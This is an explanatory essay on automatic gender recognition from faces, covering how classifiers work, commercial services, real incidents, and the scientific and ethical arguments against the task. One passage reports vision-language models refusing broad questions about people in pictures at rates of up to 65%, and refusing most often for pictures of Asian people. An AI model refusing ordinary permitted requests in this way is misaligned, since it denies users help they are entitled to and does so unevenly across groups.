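# Automatic gender recognition from faces: the objections to the task and the case for auditing it

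## What gender classifiers do and where they are used

A gender classifier is a program that takes a picture of a person, usually of the face, and labels the person's gender, nearly always as "male" or "female". Researchers call the task automatic gender recognition (AGR), and companies sell it as one of many features in their face-analysis services. Some people who study AGR think nobody should do it, because a face does not show a person's gender and the labels hurt people who never asked to be labeled. Others point out that the systems already run in public, and want outsiders to test them and publish the error rates. Still others think the tool is worth keeping.

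### From photograph to label

*Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) divides automatic gender recognition into four steps. First, the software finds the face in the picture and crops it out. Second, it resizes and aligns the face, evens out brightness and contrast, and removes the neck and background. Third, it turns the crop into a list of numbers, a step called feature extraction. Many systems locate landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, and measure their relative positions; others describe the texture of the whole face, and neural networks learn from examples which patterns to measure. Finally, a classifier trained on a large set of faces with gender labels uses the numbers to assign a gender label to the new face.

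A basic classifier turns the list of numbers into a label with simple arithmetic. It multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training, adds up the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the engineers coded "female" as 1, then p is the score for "female" and 1 − p is the score for "male". A total of z = 2 gives 0.88 for "female" and 0.12 for "male". The program compares p with a threshold, usually 0.5, and returns the label for whichever side p falls on. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) describes lightweight classifiers of this kind trained on face features from general image models. With most of the models, they reached about 99.9% accuracy on AgeDB, a collection of face photographs with gender labels.

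Because the two scores add up to 1, one of them is always at least 0.5. The program therefore always returns a gender, and has no output for "neither" or "can't tell". In *How Computers See Gender*, a 2019 study of ten commercial services, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker found that whenever a service reported a score, the score for the gender it returned was never below 0.5. One reply from the vendor Kairos gave 0.99999 for male and 0.00001 for female. Another vendor, Clarifai, scored a picture of a young woman standing next to a statue at 0.500002 female and 0.49997 male, and still returned female.

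Developers can reduce this problem by raising the threshold, for instance by discarding every label that scores below 0.9. ITIF (2019), a Washington technology think tank, made this point when it criticised an early test of gender classifiers for ignoring the scores. But in 2019 Microsoft, Face++ and Baseapp returned gender results without any score, so their customers could not filter labels this way. A score also measures only how clearly a face falls on one side of the line between the two groups in the training data. A person who is neither a man nor a woman, but whose face resembles one of those groups, will get a label with a high score.

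### Classifying a face and matching a face

Gender classification is easy to confuse with face detection and face recognition. Face detection determines whether and where a picture contains a face. Face recognition matches a face to a known identity, either by checking that two pictures show the same person or by searching a database for a name. Gender classification belongs to what *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) calls facial analysis, which also covers age and smiles. A single reply from a commercial service can combine results from more than one of these tasks. For example, Amazon's Rekognition service returns a general "confidence" value, which AWS's *FaceDetail* reference page defines as the confidence that the box contains a face "and not a different object such as a tree", and a separate confidence value for the gender label.

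The 2018 lock-out of transgender Uber drivers shows why the distinction matters. Uber's Real-Time ID Check, launched in September 2016, asks drivers at random for a selfie. According to Uber (2017), Microsoft software finds the face in the selfie, extracts features such as eye position and face shape, and compares them with those in the verified picture on the driver's account. The driver can start work if they match; otherwise Uber blocks the account while it investigates.

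Janey Webb, a driver in Iowa, began her gender transition around the time she joined Uber in October 2017, and she uploaded new photographs as her appearance changed. According to CNBC's *Some transgender drivers are being kicked off Uber's app* (2018), Uber deactivated her account just before the Fourth of July. Uber's support line told her that one of her photos did not match her driving licence. She drove two hours to the company's only in-person centre in the state, where staff called the deactivation a mistake. She lost about three days' work, and Uber did not reimburse her.

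No step in that process produced a gender label. Even a flawless gender classifier would not have helped Webb, because the system failed to match pictures of her from before and during her transition. Even Raji and colleagues blame "facial analysis systems" for the Uber lock-outs, although their own definitions classify the failure as one of face verification. The mistake is understandable, because in 2019 Microsoft's face service offered both verification and gender labels. The problems continued after 2018. The Los Angeles Times (2021) described a delivery driver who resubmitted her documents after Uber advertised a way for transgender drivers to update their names and photos. Uber rejected her new profile photo as fraudulent and removed her permanently.

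### What the "gender" field might mean

In this field, "gender" can mean at least four things. Sex assigned at birth is the sex that officials record for a newborn, nearly always male or female, even for intersex babies, whose bodies do not fit either pattern neatly. Gender identity is the gender a person knows themselves to be, which others learn when the person tells them. It matches the sex assigned at birth for cisgender (cis) people but not for transgender (trans) people. Non-binary people are neither simply men nor simply women. Gender expression is how someone presents through hair, clothes, make-up and manner. Perceived gender is the gender that observers assign to a person from appearance. Misgendering someone means treating them as, or calling them, a gender they are not.

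A trans woman in the first months of her transition may still have short hair and wear a man's suit to work. She was assigned male at birth, her expression at the office is masculine, and strangers take her for a man, but she is a woman. A classifier that returns "male" agrees with three of the four meanings and misgenders her.

Vendors rarely explain what they mean by gender. Of the eight services whose gender terms Scheuerman and colleagues list, seven returned "male" and "female" (or M and F), which are words for sex, as genders. The eighth, Clarifai, named its field "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, is now more explicit than most. It describes Rekognition's label as a prediction from the physical appearance of a face in one image and tells customers not to use it to determine gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor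 in a long wig and earrings, whom the software might label female. For celebrities, whose identity Rekognition can look up, AWS has a separate field called "known gender identity", with the values male, female, nonbinary and unlisted.

A classifier's "gender" output is usually best read as perceived gender, because people labelled most training sets by looking at the pictures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of the people that image generators draw, explicitly uses "gender" to mean perceived presentation "rather than biological sex or selfidentified gender". IMDB-WIKI, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, instead takes its gender labels from online profiles, which are closer to how the celebrities are publicly known than to what a stranger would guess. The meaning of a "gender" field therefore depends partly on where the training labels came from, which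 customers seldom know.

### Uses, actual and proposed

The best-known public use was a one-day ticket discount in Berlin. On 18 March 2019, Equal Pay Day in Germany, the city's transport company BVG sold women a ticket at 21% off, to match the gap between men's and women's average earnings. According to the campaign's awards entry at Cannes Lions (2019), more than 600 machines sold the ticket, and one specially modified machine at Alexanderplatz station used gender recognition to identify women. The Local reported that a day ticket cost €5.50 instead of €7 and that BVG said it would treat a man caught with one as a fare dodger. Ordinary machines sold the ticket to anyone, so the discount did not need the camera, which served mainly to attract attention. Os Keyes, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a leading critic of AGR, called the episode "an exclusionary stunt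 that legitimizes the technology" in an interview with VentureBeat. Keyes worried that friendly uses make the technology familiar, which makes harmful uses easier to introduce.

Advertisers use gender classifiers to choose which adverts people see. Scientific American's *Can Gender Be Computed?* describes an advertising screen in a Norwegian pizzeria that showed women adverts for salad and men adverts for meat. Customers learned that it was guessing their gender only when the software crashed and displayed its code. Shops and event organisers can also use classifiers to count crowds. Kairos offers to report the gender mix of the people in a set of photographs without needing to enrol or identify anyone, and sells marketers tools that analyse faces in live video. Scheuerman and colleagues list other proposed uses, including access control, real-time security and robots that adjust their behaviour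 to the person in front of them.

Some gender classifiers are used to control entry, where a wrong label can shut a person out. Giggle, an Australian social app for women, ran new members' selfies through a classifier to screen them. Keyes told VentureBeat of a housing development in Hong Kong, then about to open, that used gender recognition to help determine whether someone lived there. As a worst case, Keyes predicted that a camera at a women's toilet would alert an operator when it labelled someone male, and a trans woman would then have to deal with security guards or the police. Such uses go against AWS's advice on its own gender predictions, which is to use them for aggregate statistics, such as the share of women among a platform's users, and not for decisions that affect an individual's rights, privacy or access to services.

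Researchers who study online opinion also try to infer gender. People on social media rarely state their age, gender or race, so researchers infer them to see whose opinions they are counting. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, on users of X. The test started with names alone, then added the short biography, then posts, then the profile picture. The model could answer "male" or "female", or abstain if the evidence was weak. The annotators who supplied the correct answers had already removed every profile whose gender looked ambiguous, so the test left out the hardest cases.

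People who study bias in AI use gender classifiers as measuring tools. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) ran two free programs, FairFace and DeepFace, on faces from a very large collection of web images to find out who appears in it. The paper calls the tools imperfect but generally robust, citing reported gender accuracies of 94% for FairFace and 97.44% for DeepFace, measured on different sets of photographs.

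### What is on offer in late 2026

Anyone with an account can still buy gender classification from several commercial services. As of September 2026, Amazon Rekognition offers gender as a face attribute but returns it only on request. Tencent Cloud's *DetectFace*, updated in May 2026, includes gender, and its *DetectFaceAttributes* returns gender as a numeric code with a probability. Alibaba Cloud's *DetectImageFaces* returns gender with a confidence level, and Face++ advertises gender as part of *Face Attributes*. All three Chinese companies also sell a rating of the face's beauty or attractiveness in the same package.

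Microsoft withdrew gender classification after criticism. Its *Face Detection Operations* lists gender and emotion as retired, on the grounds that misuse of such inferences can expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Anyone can still download free programs that classify gender, such as DeepFace and FairFace.

General-purpose AI models that read images are now an alternative to all of these, but whether they will name a gender depends on the model and on how the user asks. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) records that OpenAI added refusals "for most instances of sensitive trait requests" when it gave GPT-4 the ability to read images. Two years later, Yang and colleagues built a research method on GPT-5's answers to such a request. Models are stricter about sexual orientation. In the tests of *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), a Gemini model and a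 GPT model consistently refused to answer whether a pictured person was gay or straight, and they refused more than 90% of the time when asked which of two people was more likely to be gay.

For broader questions about people in pictures, *VISTA* (2026) measured refusal rates of under 2% for GPT-4o-mini and 49% to 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision. The two models that refused often, Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL, did so most for pictures of Asian people. These models are older than those on sale in December 2026, so their rates may not carry over.

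The wording of the request can also bring back the two-label design. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) showed four open models pictures of faceless figures at work, with no gender cues. It asked for a description of what the person was doing and, separately, for a one-word answer, which leaves little room for doubt. Offering more options helps less than one might expect. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) had a model called InternVL2 choose among female, male, unclear and nonbinary for 5,675,715 figures in generated images. The model chose nonbinary 332 times, about once in 17,000. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of how grammatical gender affects generated images, had three general models vote on each image as male, female or neither, then left the "neither" images out of its percentages.

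Refusals limit only what a model writes. In the AgeDB experiment, a small classifier predicted gender from the internal features of models such as CLIP and LLaVA. These models are free to download, and anyone who has their features can train the same classifier.

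## The scientific objection that a face does not show a person's gender

Some critics think gender classifiers would be unsound even if nobody ever misused them, because a picture of a face does not contain what the software reports. The best-known version of the argument comes from Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, and it runs as follows:

- A person's gender is something the person knows, and other people learn it by being told.
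- A photograph of a face shows only how the person looks.
- A program that sees only the photograph therefore cannot recognise the person's gender. It can only assign one.

### Self-knowledge and appearance

Keyes bases the claim about self-knowledge on the existence of trans people. Other people judged a trans woman to be a boy at birth, and she knows they were wrong. If other people's judgement always decided a person's gender, nobody could be trans. Quaresmini and Zanotti likewise hold that someone who perceives herself as a woman is a woman. Philosophers call this first-person authority, meaning that a person's own account of their gender takes precedence over an observer's.

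This premise is open to dispute. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, list several rival accounts from feminist theory, which treat gender as a social position, as a performance, or as something people accomplish in everyday interactions. If gender is a social position, how strangers see a person's face helps determine that person's gender, and a photograph is directly relevant to it. Dong and Wang still put identity first, because definitions that rank something else above it can exclude trans women from the category of women. They also accept that perceived gender matters for some questions, such as who gets harassed in the street. A reader who rejects the priority of self-knowledge can reject Keyes's conclusion, and experiments on faces will not settle this disagreement.

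Quaresmini and Zanotti write that gender "cannot be inferred" from observable facial features. This is right if it means that a face does not prove a person's gender, but wrong if it means that a face is no evidence of it, because most people's appearance matches the gender they know themselves to be. Guessing someone's first language from their surname is similar. In many countries the guess would usually be right, but a surname does not determine a first language, and the person can show that the guess is wrong by speaking.

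This is why Keyes cares about the choice of verb. "Recognise" suggests that a person's gender is there in the picture for a good enough program to find. Keyes concludes that thirty years of research "has only produced systems that try to assign it".

### Construct validity

Social scientists face the same problem whenever they measure something they cannot observe. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social science methods to the debate about fairness in software. They call the unobservable thing a construct, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. To measure a construct, researchers choose things they can observe, such as income or pupils' test scores, and a rule for inferring the construct from them. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measurements capture what they are supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach argue that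 validity is always a matter of degree, and that researchers have to support claims about it with reasoning and several kinds of evidence.

One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The construct is how much care a patient needs, but the software uses predicted future cost as a proxy. Black patients had cost less to treat than white patients with the same past needs because they had less access to treatment, so even a program that predicted costs perfectly could choose the wrong patients. In one system that researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

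Three of the checks that Jacobs and Wallach describe are useful for gender classifiers. Content validity means that the measurement draws on everything that belongs to the construct and nothing else. If the construct is gender identity, a face classifier leaves out the main source, the person's own word. Convergent validity means that the results agree with an established measure, here people's own answers. Discriminant validity means that the measurement has not captured a different construct by accident. For gender classifiers, that construct would most likely be perceived gender.

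Agreement with people's own answers does not show that a program measures gender identity. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, strangers who see a photograph would guess the gender of 990 correctly and of the other 10 wrongly. A program that copied the strangers' guesses exactly would agree with people's own answers 99% of the time. It would measure perceived gender and would be wrong about all ten people whose perceived gender differs from their gender identity, yet an engineer could easily report that it measures gender identity with 99% accuracy. Overall accuracy cannot separate two constructs that coincide in nearly everyone, so a test has to look at the people for whom they differ.

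This objection matters in practice because the labels in most training sets are strangers' guesses about gender. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues point out in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* that the available data determine what a face-analysis system can do, so a better program will copy the guesses more accurately.

### What the researchers assumed

Keyes read the papers of people who build gender classifiers to find out what they take gender to be. Keyes went through the full archives of seven heavily cited journals and conferences in pattern recognition and found 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017. Gender was the subject of 28 of them, and the other 30 used gender labelling as a test case for a more general technique.

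Keyes then checked each paper for three assumptions: that gender is binary (only two categories), immutable (it cannot change) and physiological (visible in the body).

| Papers | Binary | Immutable | Physiological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focused on gender (28) | 92.9% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| Gender as a test case (30) | 96.7% | 73.3% | 40% |
| All 58 | 94.8% | 72.4% | 60.3% |

The binary column has the strongest evidence. Keyes counted a paper there if it described gender as a two-way problem, or if it labelled its data male and female without mentioning that this might leave anyone out. The evidence that papers treated gender as immutable is weaker, because few discuss the point and Keyes had to infer it. In one case, the researchers suspected that a face labelled female was "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be trans. Another paper listed gender with age and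 race as biological traits. Since everybody's age changes, that list shows at most that the researchers thought people cannot change their gender at will.

The share of test-case papers that treated gender as physiological is low mostly because many of them did not discuss how men's and women's faces differ, since their focus was the general technique. Others relied on grooming, such as treating a moustache as a sign of a man and lipstick as a sign of a woman.

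All of this rests on one researcher's reading, which stops in 2017. Pennisi, in *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems*, treats the percentages as proof that the field takes gender for an objective, measurable quantity. They are good evidence of that, but they cannot show that the field is mistaken, since a whole discipline can share a correct assumption. Keyes needs the argument about self-knowledge to show that this one is wrong.

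Keyes also examined twelve papers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. All twelve dated from 2014 or later and had used gender classifiers as research tools, nearly always to study social networks. None mentioned trans people, and none described the definition of gender built into the software or listed it as a limitation. One paper reassured readers by reporting the software's average confidence in its gender labels, 95.22%, but a high confidence score does not show whether the software draws the line between its two labels in the right place.

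Only one of the twelve, by Jisun An and Ingmar Weber, compared the software's labels with what people wrote about themselves. They inferred users' gender from words in their Twitter biographies, such as "wife", "mother" and "girl" for women and "husband", "dad" and "guy" for men. The software labelled 82% of 2,433 women female and 86% of 2,033 men male. Keyes reads this as a failure because, even among people who described themselves in binary terms, the software's labels did not match the self-descriptions of roughly one in six.

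The check itself may have caused some of those contradictions. A simple word search would count a man as a woman if his biography mentions his wife, and a profile picture may show somebody else. The same numbers also count against the view that faces carry no information about gender, since a coin toss would have agreed with about half of each group. The check therefore supports both Keyes's claim that the software is unreliable and its defenders' claim that faces correlate with gender. Later researchers relied on the more favourable finding. Keyes quotes another of the twelve papers, which called the software "reliable" on the basis of earlier work and then used it.

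### What the software looks at

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM investigated which parts of a person's appearance a classifier uses to assign gender. They worked partly with IBM's own commercial classifier and used 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries. They wanted to know why that classifier was right about 82.5% of the darker-skinned women but about 98% to 100% of everyone else.

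They tested skin colour first and found that it had little effect on its own. They made lighter copies of the darker-skinned women's portraits by changing only the brightness of the skin. With one method, 86.6% of the scores moved by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 5 of 212 women went from a wrong label to a right one. A second method, which made more realistic pictures, corrected 9. Darkening the lighter-skinned women's portraits made the label wrong for none of 296 women with the first method and for 2 with the second.

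Hair seemed a more likely explanation for the gap. The classifier was correct for 92% of darker-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. The team therefore cropped out the hair and trained new classifiers on the face alone. One of these was correct for 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women, compared with 91.5% of darker-skinned men and 96.9% of lighter-skinned men. Because the gap remained, the team concluded that hair did not cause it.

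The experiment shows that a classifier can treat groups unequally without seeing hair, but not whether a classifier that does see hair relies on it. A later experiment suggests that it may. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) reports that Balakrishnan and colleagues altered one attribute of a face at a time and found that hair length, age and facial hair biased gender labels, while skin colour did not. Quaresmini and Zanotti also report that hairstyle seems to play a crucial role, even in systems meant to analyse only the face, and that nobody has identified exactly which features carry the information.

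Muthukumar and colleagues then searched each portrait for the smallest part that would get the same label by itself. For women this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips often pink or red. For men it was the nose and forehead. They suspect that the women's pattern comes from the training set, which consisted of celebrities, who wear more make-up in photographs than most people do. They ran this search on a small network they had built, because they could not look inside IBM's product. That network classified only 70.5% of darker-skinned women correctly, and commercial classifiers may use other cues.

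Lipstick is part of gender expression and a person can remove it, while the shape of the nose and forehead is part of the body. A classifier that combines these features measures a mixture of expression and anatomy, neither of which is gender identity. The actor in AWS's example is a man with or without the wig, but the classifier may label him differently when he wears it. Jacobs and Wallach call this a lack of test-retest reliability, meaning that repeated measurements differ although the construct has stayed the same.

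In ordinary photographs the signal can come from outside the person altogether. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers on two large collections of everyday pictures in which annotators or captions had marked people as male or female. They scored each classifier by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "female" picture above a randomly chosen "male" one, so that 50% is guessing. Then they removed parts of the picture. On the collection called COCO the results were:

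| What the classifier could see | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| Only the person's outline, filled in white | 74.8% |
| The background, with a box covering the person | 70.8% |
| Only the picture's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

A program given only three colour values from a picture still predicts gender better than chance. Meister and colleagues think the colours help because many of the men stand on grassy sports fields, while the pictures of women are more often close-ups. They conclude that people should ask what a model's "gender" prediction refers to.

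The table also shows that blacking out the background lowered performance by less than one percentage point, so when the person is visible, their appearance provides nearly all the information. A service that crops the picture tightly to the face has much less background to use.

### The comparison with physiognomy

Scientists long ago discarded physiognomy, the practice of reading character and other inner traits from the face. Critics see it coming back in machine learning, and their usual example is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. According to Real Life's *controlled measures*, the pair trained software on profile pictures and found that it guessed people's sexual orientation better than humans did. The essay discusses this study alongside another that caused an uproar, in which researchers trained neural networks on police mugshots from China to look for a physical basis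 for "criminality".

Scheuerman and Brubaker (2021), in *Gender Recognition Technology*, group the sexual-orientation software with gender classifiers as programs that sort people by identity in ways that put minorities at risk. They note two complaints about the sexual-orientation software. One is that governments or others could use it to pick out gay people, and the other is that it resembles physiognomy. The second complaint is about evidence rather than harm, so it would hold even if nobody ever used the software.

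In their critique, *Do Algorithms Reveal Sexual Orientation or Just Expose Our Stereotypes?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors attribute much of the software's success to grooming, glasses and camera angle. People choose their own profile pictures, and gay and straight people may choose differently because of fashion and whom they hope to attract. Software that picks up these habits will beat chance, and may well beat human guessers, without detecting anything about sexual orientation in facial structure. A high score is therefore no defence against the charge of physiognomy, because either facial structure or these habits could produce it. To find out which the software relies on, researchers have to remove or alter the suspected cues one by one, as Muthukumar and colleagues and Meister and colleagues did for gender.

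The comparison with physiognomy fits the claim that gender classifiers can tell who somebody is. Like the physiognomist, the vendor infers an inner fact from a regularity in outward appearance without asking the person. The comparison fits much less well if the claim is only about appearance. People dress, cut their hair and wear makeup partly so that others will read their gender, but hardly to signal a tendency to commit crimes. A program that reports "looks feminine to most people here" is detecting a signal that many people mean to send. The comparison also does little to undermine the observation that male and female faces differ in shape, which anatomists can check with a scanner.

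Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021) make a historical version of the objection in *Auto-essentialization*, describing the gender binary as a racialised tool of colonial power and automated face analysis as an extension of it. That history is a reason to distrust the categories, but whether a given classifier measures what its vendor says it does is a separate question that needs the kind of evidence set out above.

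### What appearance does predict

Defenders of gender classification have good data on their side, including on anatomy. *Using the 3D Facial Norms Database to investigate craniofacial sexual dimorphism* compares three-dimensional scans of male and female faces from early childhood to adulthood. It uses Procrustes distance, which measures how much two shapes differ after adjusting for position, rotation and size. The distance between the average male and the average female face was 0.014 in early childhood, 0.025 in adolescence and 0.031 in adulthood, and the difference was statistically significant in every age group. Male faces were also larger at every age.

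Pokorný, Pavlovič and Kleisner (2024), in *Sexual Dimorphism*, state that these differences are enough to classify a face by sex, even when clothes, hair and jewellery are not visible. Anatomists are still refining the measurements. Da Silva, Hoskens and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring sexual dimorphism in human faces*, compared two standard methods on 540 men and 540 women, because studies using different methods had reached conflicting results about what the differences are linked to. Solazzo, Gibelli and colleagues (2026), in *How Sex Shapes Facial Morphology in Adults*, collected reference data on Italian adults for use in surgery and forensic work. Nobody in this literature doubts that the differences exist, but they are differences between averages, as with height, and they concern sex. Some defenders argue that the software detects sex, although it is labelled as recognising gender.

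The evidence on self-reported gender supports the defenders even more strongly. In their 2019 test of commercial services, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker took as correct the hashtags that Instagram users had chosen for their own pictures. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti's table of the results, the services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft returned "female" for an average of 98.3% of the pictures tagged #woman and "male" for 97.6% of those tagged #man. People who post a picture under #woman may present more conventionally than women in general, so these figures may overstate the software's accuracy, but they are still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

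Gender classifiers predict the gender people report much better than chance, as anyone with a test set can show. So one popular form of the objection is false, as is the claim that a face carries no information about gender.

### What is left of the objection

The claim about measurement still holds, because the high agreement with people's own answers comes from the large majority whose appearance matches their identity. When the two differ, the software labels people by appearance. In the Instagram test, average agreement fell to 70.5% for trans men, and every label was wrong for non-binary people, whose gender is not one of the software's two possible answers. A valid measure of gender identity would have to work in these cases too.

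These errors also do not average out. Jacobs and Wallach use height to illustrate the difference between random and systematic errors. If each measurement of someone's height is a little off at random, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so collecting more profiles does not remove the error. Errors in gender labels resemble those in the dating profiles. A trans man whose jaw and cheeks lead the software to answer "female" today will probably get the same answer from his next ten photographs, so taking more pictures would make the result more consistent without correcting it.

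A vendor can avoid the objection by claiming to measure only perceived gender. Dong and Wang argue that gender identity cannot be predicted, but that perceived gender can sometimes be measured validly if the results describe groups and the researcher specifies whose perception is meant and in what setting. In their example, a recruiter might take a woman called Alex for a man on paper and for a woman at the interview. Neither impression is her gender, but either could affect whether she gets the job, so a study of hiring may need to measure both. AI-generated images are the easiest case because the people in them do not exist and have no gender identity to get wrong.

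Even the smaller claim that a classifier measures perceived gender takes work to establish for software that looks only at faces. Keyes cites sociologists who found that people judge each other's gender by posture, dress and voice, and then point to the body to justify a decision they have already made. Dong and Wang raise the same difficulty about studies that use face classifiers to count men and women in films, since an audience also hears the actors speak and how other characters address them. To support the claim, a classifier's makers would have to collect judgements from the people whose perception matters, in conditions like those in which they normally make them, and compare these with the classifier's output. For a study of hiring, Dong and Wang suggest asking recruiters.

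## The ethical objection to classifying people without asking them

Suppose a vendor accepts the scientific objection and sells its software as a measure of perceived gender only. A trans woman may still find a security guard waiting for her because a camera took her for a man. Critics of gender classifiers object to harms like this one, and many of them also object to the labelling itself. They make three separate claims:

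- Wrong labels hurt people.
- Correct labels can hurt people too.
- Labelling a person's gender without asking wrongs that person, whatever the label says and whatever follows from it.

A reader can accept any of these objections and reject the others. Whether labels hurt people is a question about consequences, so evidence about real systems and people can settle much of it. The claim about consent is a moral one, so a survey could show how many people share it but not whether they are right.

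### When the label is wrong

The main example in Keyes is the toilet camera that alerts an operator, an idea that comes from technical papers. A non-binary person could set off the alarm at both doors. The papers don't specify what the operator does after an alert, so Keyes considers the options. The operator could check the person's ID, which fails trans people who have not been able to change their documents. The operator could also send the person to the toilet for the sex assigned to them at birth, send them out of the building, or call the police, as people already do when they object to a trans person using a toilet. Since trans people face discrimination and violence from the police, Keyes concludes that the system would "automate the possibility of violence".

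This is a forecast based on published proposals and on what happens to trans people without any cameras, and Keyes gives no case in which a classifier's label led to a police call. The proposals do show which error their supporters fear most. Keyes quotes a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which warns that labelling a male as female could allow "suspicious or threatening activity". An operator who shares that worry will require a higher score before the software returns "female", which will stop more women with masculine faces, trans and cis.

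Most errors would have milder results. One paper imagines a billboard that shows cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who sees it switch to dresses as he approaches is, in Keyes's words, "unlikely to feel particularly good about it". Keyes argues that an error rate that falls mainly on one population is discrimination, even if all software makes mistakes and trans people are a small group. Keyes adds that trans people already live with everyone else's errors about them.

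Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a 2024 questionnaire by Kai Jacobsen and colleagues in which 59% of non-binary participants said that people misgendered them daily. Among trans participants who identified as men or women, 25% said this happened daily and another 43% said it happened weekly. Quaresmini and Zanotti also cite research linking misgendering to depression, constant watchfulness and higher suicide rates.

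*Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, cites a US survey in which 41% of trans respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 4.6% of the general population. The rate was 56% among respondents who were regularly misgendered at work. Colleagues who regularly misgender someone may also harass or exclude them, so the survey cannot show how much of the difference comes from the misgendering.

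This research also concerns misgendering by people, and there is much less evidence on misgendering by software. *MisgenderMender* (2024), a project on tools that detect and correct misgendering, surveyed 33 adults in the US who were not cisgender or had at some point changed the terms they use for their gender. Most had encountered misgendering on social media, and about a quarter had encountered it in AI-generated content. That is misgendering in text, which a face classifier does not necessarily produce.

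### Whether a machine's mistake feels worse

In a 2018 study, Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 trans people by phone about automatic gender recognition, for about 85 minutes on average. Three participants worked in technology. The researchers asked for general impressions, then described possible uses in marketing, security and robotics, choosing examples that were neither plainly good nor plainly bad. They also asked participants to imagine software getting their gender right and getting it wrong.

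All 13 participants had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people being classified. Nine had used face recognition, and several spoke warmly of the control that online profiles gave them over how others saw them, so their concerns did not come from a general dislike of technology. They worried that companies would store and sell their data, that cameras would track them, and that someone would put a detector on a toilet door. One expected software to flag trans people as frauds. Another feared that the US government would use it to keep trans people out of public jobs.

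The participants disagreed about whether a machine's mistake is worse than a person's. Seven thought it was. Some expected to have no chance to correct the machine's mistake, whereas "people you can correct", as one of the technologists said. Others thought a wrong label would feel like a finding about them, because computers seem objective. One participant knew that software carries its makers' biases and still thought its mistake was worse, because a whole team would have made it. Three participants thought there was no difference, since people design the software. The remaining three would mind a machine's mistake less. One would think "this machine is stupid", and another pointed out that a machine means nothing by it.

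The interviews give a good account of the worries and the reasons for them, but they cannot show how common each view is, because Hamidi and colleagues recruited through Facebook groups, personal contacts and flyers in trans community centres. The study also did not use a classifier to label the participants.

In *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024) put a working classifier inside an online survey. They had trained it on 2,000 celebrity photographs, and it could answer only "man" or "woman". Participants submitted a picture of their face, saw the label, reported whether it was right and rated their discomfort from 1 to 10. They then rated their agreement with three statements: that misgendering by a machine is worse than misgendering by a human, that it is better, and that there is no difference.

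The statement that the machine's mistake is worse received the most "strongly agree" responses. But Beretta and colleagues add that an almost equal number of responses treated the machine's mistake as less serious or no different. The split was roughly the same in the interviews.

The survey adds little weight to that finding. Beretta and colleagues call the results preliminary and give no sample size in the text. Participants who agreed that machine misgendering is worse also tended to agree that it is better. These statements contradict each other, so some people probably misread them or agreed with everything, though the paper takes the pattern as a sign of consistency. The paper also reports one result in both directions, first saying that people who make less effort to express their gender facially felt more discomfort, and later that people who make more effort may be more prone to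 distress. The classifier also seems to have given its actual guess, so participants whom it labelled correctly had no machine error to react to.

### When the label is right

The Norwegian pizzeria screen that showed salad to women and meat to men did harm when it labelled a woman correctly, because it then showed her the stereotype. Keyes advises designers to ask whether they need to know gender. An advertiser wants to know what a person is likely to buy, and can often use the person's interests instead. Keyes also notes that several papers propose counting the women who enter a shop but none proposes counting the men, and asks, "Can men not shop?"

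Exposure is a more serious harm. According to *What is automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation?*, a campaign page by the digital-rights organisation Access Now, governments and companies use such software to identify and track people, including at airport check-in terminals. A terminal could compare the software's label with the sex recorded in a passport. If the software correctly labelled a trans woman "female" but her country had refused to change her passport, the terminal would report a mismatch, and whoever dealt with it would learn that she is trans. One technologist interviewed by Hamidi and colleagues described the worst outcome as "being able to out any trans person".

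A correct gender label harms someone by exposing them only when it is combined with a record of who they are and someone else will act on the mismatch. The claim that correct labels hurt people is therefore strongest for systems that link the label to an identity. An advertising screen that immediately discards each face image exposes nobody. It can still stereotype people, though a mailing list can do that too.

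### Labelling as a wrong in itself

Suppose a shop uses a camera to count the women among its visitors. The camera labels every visitor correctly, and the shop deletes the pictures and labels every evening. No visitor learns of the label, and nothing happens to anyone because of it. Someone who objects to this camera has to object to the labelling itself.

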